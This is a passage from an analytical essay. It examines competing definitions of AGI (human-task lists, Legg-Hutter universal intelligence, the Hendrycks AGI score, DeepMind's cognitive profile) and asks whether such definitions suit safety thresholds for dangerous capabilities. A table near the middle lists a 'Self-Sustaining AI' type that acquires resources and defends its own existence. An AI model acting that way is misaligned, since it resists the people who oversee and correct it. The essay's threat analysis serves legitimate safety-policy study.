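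Against the claim about ordinary adults, Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with many tasks people find easy and do well at many that people find hard. For example, computers mastered chess long before robots could walk reliably, even though walking feels much easier to people. Goldfeder and colleagues explain that skills our ancestors needed to survive come easily to us because of evolution, however complicated those skills are. A person's sense of which tasks are basic is therefore a poor guide to the range of possible tasks.

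They use chess again to argue against the claim about training. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, but the best programs easily beat him, and writing a program that can do so is no longer hard. Carlsen is good at chess only by comparison with other people. LeCun attributes this to humans lacking the memory and speed to search enough possible moves.

The chess example is weak evidence for Goldfeder and colleagues' claim that human abilities are narrow. Morris and colleagues distinguish performance from generality, and Carlsen's weakness is one of performance, at a game that people can learn. Better evidence would be a task that people can't learn at all. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, but some blind people learn to navigate by clicking their tongues, even if far less well than bats. A better example is judging whether a mutation is harmful from the letters of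 a genome alone, as the DNA model Evo 2 does. As far as anyone knows, no amount of training would enable a person to do this.

How much the circularity matters depends on what people do with the definition. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and in October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). That use of the term is fine, but it doesn't imply that a system lacking some human abilities can't do much of importance. A company that assumed so could end up with a safety threshold that triggers too late.

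### Whether brains are general in principle

Hassabis accused LeCun of "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". His argument relies on the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. He holds that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, so in theory they can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he thought it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

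Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but they argue that it wouldn't matter if they were, because real people have finite memory, time and attention. A calculation about memory alone supports their argument. A rule that turns the answers to sixty yes-or-no questions into a single yes or no must cover 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible sets of answers. Each set can be assigned a yes or a no, so there are about 2^(10¹⁸) such rules. If a brain stores 10¹⁶ bits, it can be in at most 2^(10¹⁶) states, so it can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the rules.

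But the same is true of any computer anyone could build, so by that standard nothing is general, and the word no longer distinguishes one system from another. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, includes too much. A person with enough paper could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand, but if the program takes ten billion steps to choose a move and the person manages one step per second, each move would take about 317 years. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs much more slowly than the original. Easwaran thinks it could be much less intelligent for that reason.

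LeCun and Hassabis disagree largely because they assume different resources. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that a system can be general only relative to a set of tasks, how often each task occurs, a measure of success, and the resources available, such as computing power, memory and time. Hassabis may be right that a brain with unlimited resources would be general, but LeCun is surely right that a brain with only one lifetime to use is specialized. Safety thresholds should assume realistic resources, because an attacker who needs centuries for each step poses no practical threat.

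### A definition of intelligence without humans

The "universal intelligence" that Hassabis mentioned has a mathematical definition. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter proposed it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed about seventy informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for this is:

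Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. It can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far, including a person pressing keys.
- μ (mu) is an environment, such as a game, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
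- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The sum needs weights because it covers infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that the measure, like an intelligence test, rewards agents that prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, but its fifth is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong.

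Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, has very low universal intelligence. If it takes 500 bits to describe chess and 12 bits to describe a simple guessing game, the guessing game has a weight of 2⁻¹² (1 in 4,096) and chess has a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, which is practically zero. Deep Blue can play only chess, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards.

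Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because nobody can calculate K in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from slow programs that eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they were proposing a definition rather than a test. They suggest a practical test could use a sample of environments and a version of complexity that takes running time into account. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts such a test, and also describes the original measure as unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

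The measure also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, because K is the length of a program in that language. Switching languages can make one environment's program ten bits longer relative to another's. That changes the environments' relative weights by a factor of 1,024, which can reverse the ranking of two agents. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents but admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution.

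The weighting is a bigger problem for safety. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. A hospital's computer network takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so the ability to break into it adds almost nothing to Υ. An agent with a very high Υ would probably learn to break in, because it would be good at learning most things. But a system that was excellent at hacking and useless at everything else would score about as badly as Deep Blue. A threshold based on universal intelligence would therefore miss this system, even though it would be free of human bias.

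### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the No Free Lunch theorem to argue that no system can do everything. Suppose a learner has to label eight cases yes or no, and has seen the correct labels for seven of them. Two labellings fit what it has seen, one with a yes for the eighth case and one with a no. If both are equally likely, the learner has a 50% chance of being right whatever it predicts. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible yes-or-no labelling problems, every learner gets half of the unseen cases right.

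This average mostly covers problems that have no pattern to learn. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) explain in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all random data is impossible to compress. At most about one random string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Real data is much more orderly. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real data sets to well below their original size, which they could not have done if the labels had been random. They also rearranged tables of data about airline delays and online clicks into images, and neural networks designed for vision still learned to predict the labels.

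One learner can therefore do well on many of the problems people actually face, if those problems share enough structure. How much they share is an empirical question that the theorem doesn't answer. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets practically none. But this assumes the tasks have nothing in common, whereas someone who has learned algebra doesn't have to learn it again for physics.

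Their practical evidence for specialisation is better. Training a model on several tasks can make it worse at some of them when the tasks compete for its capacity, and AlphaFold made its major advance by concentrating on protein structure. This is a reason to expect specialised systems to reach some dangerous capabilities first, but it doesn't show that a list of human tasks would omit those capabilities.

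### The claim that AGI has already arrived

Goldfeder and colleagues reject the human standard and conclude that nothing is general, not even people. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature* by the academics Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, also objects to anthropocentrism but argues that existing language models are already AGI. A month earlier, Hassabis had described current systems as "nowhere near" AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

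Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They assume that humans are generally intelligent, setting aside the view that nobody is. They then drop requirements that individual people don't meet, which include perfection, mastery of every field and superhuman ability, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. Johnson adds that an intelligent system need not work like a human brain. Chen and his co-authors judge AI as people judge one another, by what it says and does.

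Chen and his co-authors sort this evidence into levels. The lowest is basic literacy and conversation, as in the Turing test, where a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. In one 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual people. The expert level requires gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and doctorate-level problem-solving in several fields, and Chen and his co-authors judged that the best models had reached it. A superhuman level above that consists of revolutionary discoveries, but they don't require it because hardly any humans reach it.

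The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, noticed that this definition is itself anthropocentric. When critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and his co-authors call the objection biased and point out that an alien who communicated only by radio could still be intelligent. Story agrees, but argues that the alien doesn't meet their definition of AGI if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that humans do. They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain where cognition ends, and a list of human abilities would still determine the answer.

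Another philosopher, Tim Maudlin, objects to judging intelligence by behaviour. In principle, an enormous table of prepared answers could pass any typed test without being intelligent. People can infer intelligence from each other's behaviour partly because they know that a human brain produced it. Legg and Hutter consider the same objection and aren't troubled by it, since they care only about how well a system performs. For safety they are mostly right, because a table containing instructions for breaking into a power station would be as dangerous as a mind that worked them out. But the mechanism matters for predicting what a system will do in untested situations.

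Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the definition. They say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, including in unfamiliar situations, though Gubrud's original definition was about replacing human minds in military and industrial operations. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to give confident answers anyway. Their argument about mathematics is less convincing now, because they dismissed AI proofs as recombinations of known techniques on isolated problems, and AI systems have since proved much harder results.

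Robustness is a reasonable requirement for AGI, but it would be a poor condition for a safety threshold, because an attacker who can try many times can succeed with a model that works only occasionally.

The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) challenges the question itself, describing human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that AI may have reached it in one sense and not in another. That seems right, and it helps explain how two groups could both try to avoid human bias and reach such different conclusions. A developer can't use either conclusion to determine whether a particular model can do a particular dangerous thing.

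### What AI systems have and people don't

Some differences between AI systems and people affect risk regardless of how general human cognition is. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, each with everything the original has learned. Suppose a model succeeds at some attack once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who compares it with a professional will judge it far less capable. But if 5,000 copies each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. At $2 per attempt, that costs $10,000. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and it overstates the chance of success if every copy fails for the same reason or if the target shuts down after the first few attempts.

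Speed matters mainly because the defenders are human. A model that works fifty times as fast as a person can do a year's work in about a week, while the people who have to fix the weaknesses it finds still need time to coordinate and sleep. Breadth of knowledge matters when a system can apply it. Google's search engine has long been able to recall more than any person, as *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) notes, and nobody calls it AGI. But a system that can apply expert knowledge from many fields to a single harmful project could replace a whole group of conspirators. Anyone planning such a project now has to recruit several specialists, any of whom might refuse or call the police.

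Large organisations do have something like these properties. A government agency with 5,000 hackers resembles 5,000 copies of a model, although such an agency takes years to build and few governments can afford one. Fletcher and Khan point out that some discussions of AGI imply a comparison with many humans together rather than with one. The choice of comparison matters for safety because a model that falls short of a good professional may still be able to do work that previously required an agency.

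A definition of intelligence that doesn't refer to humans may leave out speed and efficiency. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the agent and the environment take turns, so a slow agent can score as well as a fast one. They deliberately leave out efficiency, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Chen and his co-authors also treat speed and efficiency as possible results of intelligence rather than parts of it. These choices make sense for defining intelligence, but a system's danger depends heavily on its speed and cost. Majumdar's approach is more useful for judging danger because it requires anyone who calls a system general to specify how much time and computing power it may use.

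Other AI abilities go beyond what people can do at any speed. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported in February 2026 that its IsoDDE system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest cases of predicting how proteins and small molecules fit together. The company built it to find medicines, but similar predictions could in principle help someone design a poison. People can't make such predictions nearly this accurately by inspecting the molecules, so scoring the system as a percentile of human performance would hide its improvement over AlphaFold 3.

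### Why a human set of tasks may still suit safety

A threshold based on human tasks could still cover most of the dangers even if people can do only a tiny fraction of possible tasks. Nearly all the tasks that people can't do are like the random rules about sixty questions, and no one could hurt anybody by mastering them. Goldfeder and colleagues also have to decide which tasks matter when they propose the speed of learning new tasks as a better goal than AGI. They count only tasks that have "utility", and leave it to others to decide which those are.

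Severe harm to people comes largely through things that people have made. Engineers designed power grids and hospital networks for human operators and wrote the manuals in human languages. Laboratory equipment suits human hands. An attacker usually has to get past passwords, suppliers, guards and colleagues, all of which people deal with every day. A list of tasks that humans do may therefore cover most of the steps in a realistic attack, even though it covers almost none of the theoretically possible tasks.

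This argument is weakest in biology, because nobody designed viruses or proteins for people to understand. It also has limits in software. People wrote the code that runs a bank, but no single person can keep millions of lines of it in mind, and a machine might find a weakness by a method no human would use. An evaluator can still detect that ability by checking whether the machine can break in.

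The larger difficulty is how definitions of AGI weight the human tasks they include. These definitions include tasks because the tasks are economically valuable or represent the main human mental abilities. Dangerous tasks are a small part of either selection, so a high overall score is weak evidence of whether a system can do them.

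## How human ability tests are turned into an AGI score

A regulator who wanted general ability to trigger safeguards would first need a way to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an "AGI score" from 0 to 100, where 100 means that a system matches a well-educated adult on all of their tests. In October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27 and GPT-5 at 57. None of the seventeen company thresholds uses this score, but its arithmetic is explicit enough that one can work out what a threshold based on it would catch and miss.

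### From a theory of human intelligence to 100 points

The score draws on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The classification has three levels. The top level is the general factor, which summarises the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as working memory, and the bottom level contains dozens of narrow ones, such as repeating a list of digits. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow the theory to some extent.

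Hendrycks and colleagues, who include Kevin McGrew, one of the theory's main developers, derive ten abilities from the broad level and give each 10 points. In people, the ability to solve unfamiliar puzzles strongly predicts performance on other tests, which might justify giving it a higher weight. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI systems, so they weight all ten abilities equally, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

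| Ability | Examples of what the tests require | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, popular culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding long documents, writing essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Logic puzzles, planning, working out what someone else knows | 0 | 7 |
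| Working memory | Rearranging a list, comparing sounds, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a face after two days' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil in one minute, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising and generating images, rotating shapes mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, keeping a beat | 0 | 6 |
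| Speed | Reaction time, reading speed, moving a mouse pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each ability consists of smaller tests, most of them worth one or two points. If test j is worth wⱼ points and a system earns a fraction xⱼ of them, then

AGI score = Σ wⱼ × xⱼ

where the weights add up to 100 and no fraction can exceed 1.

Some pass marks are based on human results. Raven's Progressive Matrices is a puzzle test in which the test taker finds the shape that completes a pattern. A system gets no points for scoring below the human median, one for reaching the median and two for reaching the 90th percentile. It takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, so it can earn up to four points.

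Other pass marks are cut-offs on AI benchmarks. A model earns four points if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Cutting the rate from 40% to 6% would earn none of these points, while a further cut to 4% would earn all four.

Anyone can grade a system by hand, though few seem to have tried, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect that graders may reach different totals. In August 2026 their website for the definition still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, guesses that GPT-5.4 would score higher than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside software that lets it work as an agent, but doubts that it would reach 100. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, puts the chance of a score of at least 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

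### The ceiling at human level

GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, where the hardest questions are at the level of school competitions, undergraduate probability and multivariable calculus. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), an internal model produced the proposed proof, and OpenAI then used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify it. Neither model could score higher in mathematics than GPT-5 did a year earlier, because 10 points is the maximum.

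The same is nearly true of everything language models do best. GPT-5 has 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics. The missing point is for culture, which covers current affairs and things like recognising a famous face or song.

The ceiling in science is more worrying for safety. A system can earn both science points by getting the top grade on two Advanced Placement exams, which American students take in secondary school. GPT-4 had both points in 2023. A model that matched the best virologists' knowledge of viruses would get the same two, so the knowledge part of the score can't reflect any of models' progress in biology since GPT-4. Programming isn't one of the ten abilities, and a model could become much better at writing software for attacks without gaining a point.

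Hendrycks and colleagues also cap speed scores. They award each speed point for matching an average well-educated adult, so a model that reads a hundred times faster than a person still gets one point for reading speed. GPT-5 gets that point.

These ceilings make sense in a definition of human-level AI. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to compare AI with a single educated adult and explicitly rejected a comparison with the combined knowledge of all educated adults. The ceilings would become a problem if someone took a score that had stopped rising as evidence that the AI was no longer becoming more dangerous.

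### How much depends on sight, hearing and speed

Vision and hearing make up 20 of the 100 points, and 8 of the 10 points for working memory require sounds or images. A system that worked only with text could earn some of the 10 points for speed, for instance by reading quickly. But it would lose those other 28 points, so it could score at most 72, even if it did everything possible in text better than any human. Much of the work of breaking into a computer network, however, involves only text.

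GPT-5 is 43 points short of AGI. It loses 17 points on vision, hearing and speed, 6 on remembering sounds and images over short periods, 16 on long-term memory, 3 on reasoning and 1 on culture. So more than half of the gap involves seeing, hearing or reacting quickly.

Dropping these three abilities and rescaling the other seven changes the totals less than one might expect. GPT-5 would get 44 of 70 points, or 63%, and GPT-4 would get 24, or 34%. The weights matter more when two systems have different strengths. On the original ten-ability scale, a system with full marks in vision, hearing, speed and all three kinds of memory, and zero in everything else, would score 60 and outrank GPT-5, though it could not read, add or solve a new problem. Nobody could build such a system, because the abilities depend on each other, but the scoring method allows for it.

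Sight and hearing are relevant to some threats. A model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment might help a novice more than one that needs a written description, and a natural voice is useful for fraud. But their proper weight in a measure of danger would differ from one threat to another, and it would be a coincidence if it were 20%.

Small weights can also hide large advances. "Adaptation", the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback, is worth one point. Hendrycks and colleagues relate it to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and set its own goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning as parts of agentic intelligence. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, as AGI Society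 notes. If a model with GPT-5's profile made only that advance, its AGI score would rise from 57 to 58.

### Other ways of combining the ten results

Because the ten abilities have equal weights, the AGI score is an ordinary average, and a strength in one ability can make up for a failure in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, thinks that this overstates how general a system is, and proposes a family of averages that includes stricter ones:

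M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the results for the n abilities, as percentages. When p is 1, the score is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the score approaches the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. As p falls towards minus infinity, the score approaches the lowest result.

Fourati also simulates a model that is identical to GPT-5 except that its long-term memory storage rises from 0% to 30%. The rules disagree sharply about how much of an improvement that is:

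| Rule | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with 30% for memory storage |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 57 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 54 |
| Minimum | 0 | 30 |

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. Strictly, it should be 0, because one zero score makes the whole product zero. The result is 16 mainly because the calculation replaces zero with one-millionth of full marks. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have produced about 8. The calculation also uses a slightly different total, 58.

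Fourati's preferred measure, the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, is 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. In support, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of abstract reasoning, both closer to 24 than to 58. That's weak evidence, since percentages on different tests don't share a scale. But the objection to the simple average seems right if the question is whether a system is general.

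A threat model needs a fourth rule, which checks only whether the system has every skill that the attack requires:

sᵢ ≥ cᵢ for every skill i in R

R is the set of skills required to cause the harm, and cᵢ is the required level of skill i. Skills outside R don't matter. If several routes lead to the same harm, the system needs all the skills for only one of them.

Suppose a harmful project requires scores of 90% in knowledge, 100% in reading and writing, 70% in reasoning, and nothing else. GPT-5 meets all three requirements, even though the minimum and geometric mean of its ability scores are both 0.

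No cut-off on the average score can reproduce a rule that requires specific abilities. If a harm requires full marks in four of the ten abilities, a system capable of it might score as low as 40, while a system that completely lacks one of the four might score 90. A cut-off above 40 could miss the first system, and a cut-off of 90 or below could catch the second, so every cut-off risks triggering too late or too early.

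The rule also depends on skills much more specific than these ten abilities. Making a weapon might require diagnosing why a laboratory procedure failed, which "reasoning" and "knowledge" cover only loosely. The model doesn't need to have every skill itself, since the attacker or software can supply the ones it lacks.

### Dangerous systems that can arrive before AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total AGI score can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90 overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. They don't propose the AGI score as a measure of danger.

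They also define six other types of AI that may arrive before or after AGI. Several resemble thresholds in the company frameworks:

| Type | Definition, in brief | Closest company threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Can engineer and produce new, infectious and virulent pathogens that could cause a pandemic | OpenAI's Critical biological threshold |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Can design and carry out sophisticated, multi-stage campaigns against critical infrastructure | OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold |
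| Self-Sustaining AI | Can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | None at present |
| Recursive AI | Can do the entire work of AI research and development without human input, and so create markedly more advanced systems | Google's and Anthropic's research automation thresholds |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest | None; OpenAI's superhuman scientist covers research only |
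| Replacement AI | Does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones | None |

The definitions of Pandemic AI, Cyberwarfare AI and Self-Sustaining AI describe what the system can do, as an outcome threshold does, without comparing it with people. The definition of Recursive AI refers to people only in specifying that the system doesn't need them.

This separation is sensible, and recent events support it. Astra has met OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, so something close to Cyberwarfare AI may already exist. If a law had instead tied cybersecurity safeguards to an AGI score of 95, Khoja's forecast implies an even chance that it would take effect more than two years after Astra's release.

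Hendrycks and colleagues supply dozens of tests for AGI but no tests or scores for the six other types of AI they define separately. Pandemic AI, one of the six, is a demanding standard because the system has to produce a new pathogen as well as design it. A model that guided a novice through making a known pathogen wouldn't qualify, although it would probably meet OpenAI's lower biological threshold.

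### Objections to the definition

Some critics think the definition is too easy to meet. Todd suspects that even a score of 100 wouldn't be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark. He would rather name specific capabilities, such as automating AI research. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, thinks there will probably never be a single test for AGI, because AGI is meant to be general. If they are right, a high score is weaker evidence of generality than it seems. That doesn't much affect the separate danger definitions, which don't depend on the score.

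The definition can also look too strict about tools. In the memory storage tests, the evaluator shows the system something and later asks about it in a new session, with external tools switched off. GPT-5 scores 0 on these tests. People work around this lack of memory by giving the model a lot of text at once or letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they give a brittle illusion of generality.

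It's hard to distinguish an ability from a contortion. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering is using its skill with language to make up for something it can't do in one step, yet Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a mode that allowed this. They also allow search for questions about current affairs.

The distinction between built-in memory and workarounds hardly matters for a threat model. A model that can keep track of a break-in by writing notes to a file can do the same harm as one that remembers it unaided. The memory result is still useful if the workarounds have limits. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that long contexts become expensive and eventually fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, a higher memory storage score would be an early sign that models could soon sustain longer operations, and the profile would show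 it even though the total might barely change.

### Google DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues published Google DeepMind's alternative in March 2026. In their view, earlier efforts to measure progress towards AGI covered only part of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. They list ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

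Burnell and colleagues' taxonomy differs from Hendrycks and colleagues' in ways that matter for risk. It includes writing and understanding computer code. It leaves speed out of its ten faculties because speed depends partly on hardware and networks, but Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed across all ten. They also acknowledge abilities that people don't have, such as perceiving the world through laser scanning, and leave these for later versions of the taxonomy.

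In Burnell and colleagues' protocol, evaluators first give the system a wide range of private, independently checked tasks. They then give the same tasks, with the same tools, to the representative sample of adults. Finally, they plot the share of people the system outperforms on each faculty, which produces a profile of ten percentiles with no overall score. The team has so far published profiles only for hypothetical systems.

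Leaving out the total avoids averaging across faculties, but evaluators still have to combine many tasks into one result for each faculty. A system could reach the 95th percentile in problem solving with excellent results in mathematics and mediocre ones in biology. Burnell and colleagues suggest that a statistical model of task difficulty may work better than adding up the results. This would make the percentile more reliable but wouldn't show which problems the system could solve.

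The planned sample is also a poor guide to rare expertise. If one adult in 100,000 could carry out a certain dangerous laboratory procedure, a representative sample of 1,000 adults would have about a 1% chance of including anyone who could. A model that outperformed everyone in the sample would get the same percentile whether it was far worse or far better than such an expert.

Burnell and colleagues don't claim that the profile can settle questions like this. They describe it as a complement to tests of a system in the setting where people will use it, and call those tests "absolutely critical". They expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long tasks, but they say researchers still have to establish how each faculty relates to real-world performance. A developer can't yet use a percentile for memory or reasoning to work out how close a model is to being able to carry out a particular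 attack.

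## The general factor in people and in AI models

A single score hides less the more closely abilities rise and fall together. If the models that were best at chemistry were always best at hacking and planning too, one number could represent all three, and the choice of weights would hardly matter. Psychologists have studied how abilities correlate in people for more than a century, and researchers have recently applied their methods to AI models. Studies of both people and models have found a strong general factor. Researchers disagree about what causes it, and the cause affects how well a developer can use general ability to predict dangerous abilities.

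### Spearman's finding and how to extract a factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even in subjects as different as classics and music. Researchers usually measure this tendency with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises. Later researchers found positive correlations between nearly all cognitive tests, a pattern called the positive manifold. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between human tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. They also report that the pattern appears in many cultures and in dogs, orangutans and deer.

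Spearman proposed that every test score reflects one general ability, g, plus something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If g is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. The correlations in this invented example follow that rule exactly:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
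| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

The correlations alone determine the loadings. For vocabulary, the product of its correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, divided by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, is 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The arithmetic and puzzle loadings cancel out, so 0.81 is the square of the vocabulary loading, and the loading is 0.9. Any other pair of tests gives the same answer, which shows that one factor is enough. The remaining loadings are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A squared loading is the share of a test's variance (the differences between people's scores) that is associated with g, so g accounts for 81% of the variance in vocabulary and an average of 57.5% across the four tests.

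Real data never fit this neatly, so software finds the loadings that come closest. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most total variance. It gives a somewhat higher share of variance explained because it also picks up variance specific to each test. If ten tests all correlate at 0.47, a common factor accounts for 47% of the variance, but the first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.47) / 10, or 52%. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those in random data of the same size.

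In people, the general factor (g) usually accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance in cognitive test scores, and narrower abilities, such as those in Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, account for part of the rest. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes g as a strong predictor of job performance, education and health. But it predicts individual outcomes only loosely. The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general ability and job performance at 0.51, and Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31 in a 2022 reanalysis. Even the higher figure leaves about three-quarters of the variance in job performance unexplained.

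### How tests can correlate without a general ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that Spearman's pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 10,000 independent elementary skills, and each test draws on a random selection of them. A person's score is the number of the selected skills that they have. If vocabulary uses 81% of the skills and arithmetic uses 64%, they will have about 0.81 × 0.64 × 10,000 = 5,184 skills in common. The correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

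5,184 / √(8,100 × 6,400) = 0.72

More generally, two tests that draw on shares p₁ and p₂ of the skills have a correlation of √(p₁ × p₂). If puzzles use 49% of the skills and memory uses 36%, this formula reproduces every number in the table. One factor fits perfectly, and each test's loading is the square root of its share. But the factor only measures how many skills a person has. None of the skills is general, and having one makes a person no more likely to have another.

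Thomson's account requires different tests to share many elementary skills. For two tests to correlate at 0.47, each has to use about 47% of all the elementary skills, which seems high for a vocabulary test. If each used 10%, they would correlate at only 0.1.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, mutualism, in 2006. On their account, abilities start out independent but help each other grow. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary reads more, and reading adds to the child's vocabulary. Suppose two abilities have independent starting potentials k₁ and k₂, which vary equally between people, and each ability gains a fraction m of the other:

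x₁ = k₁ + m × x₂ and x₂ = k₂ + m × x₁

The resulting correlation is 2m / (1 + m²). If m is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, about the human average, even though there was no general factor at the start.

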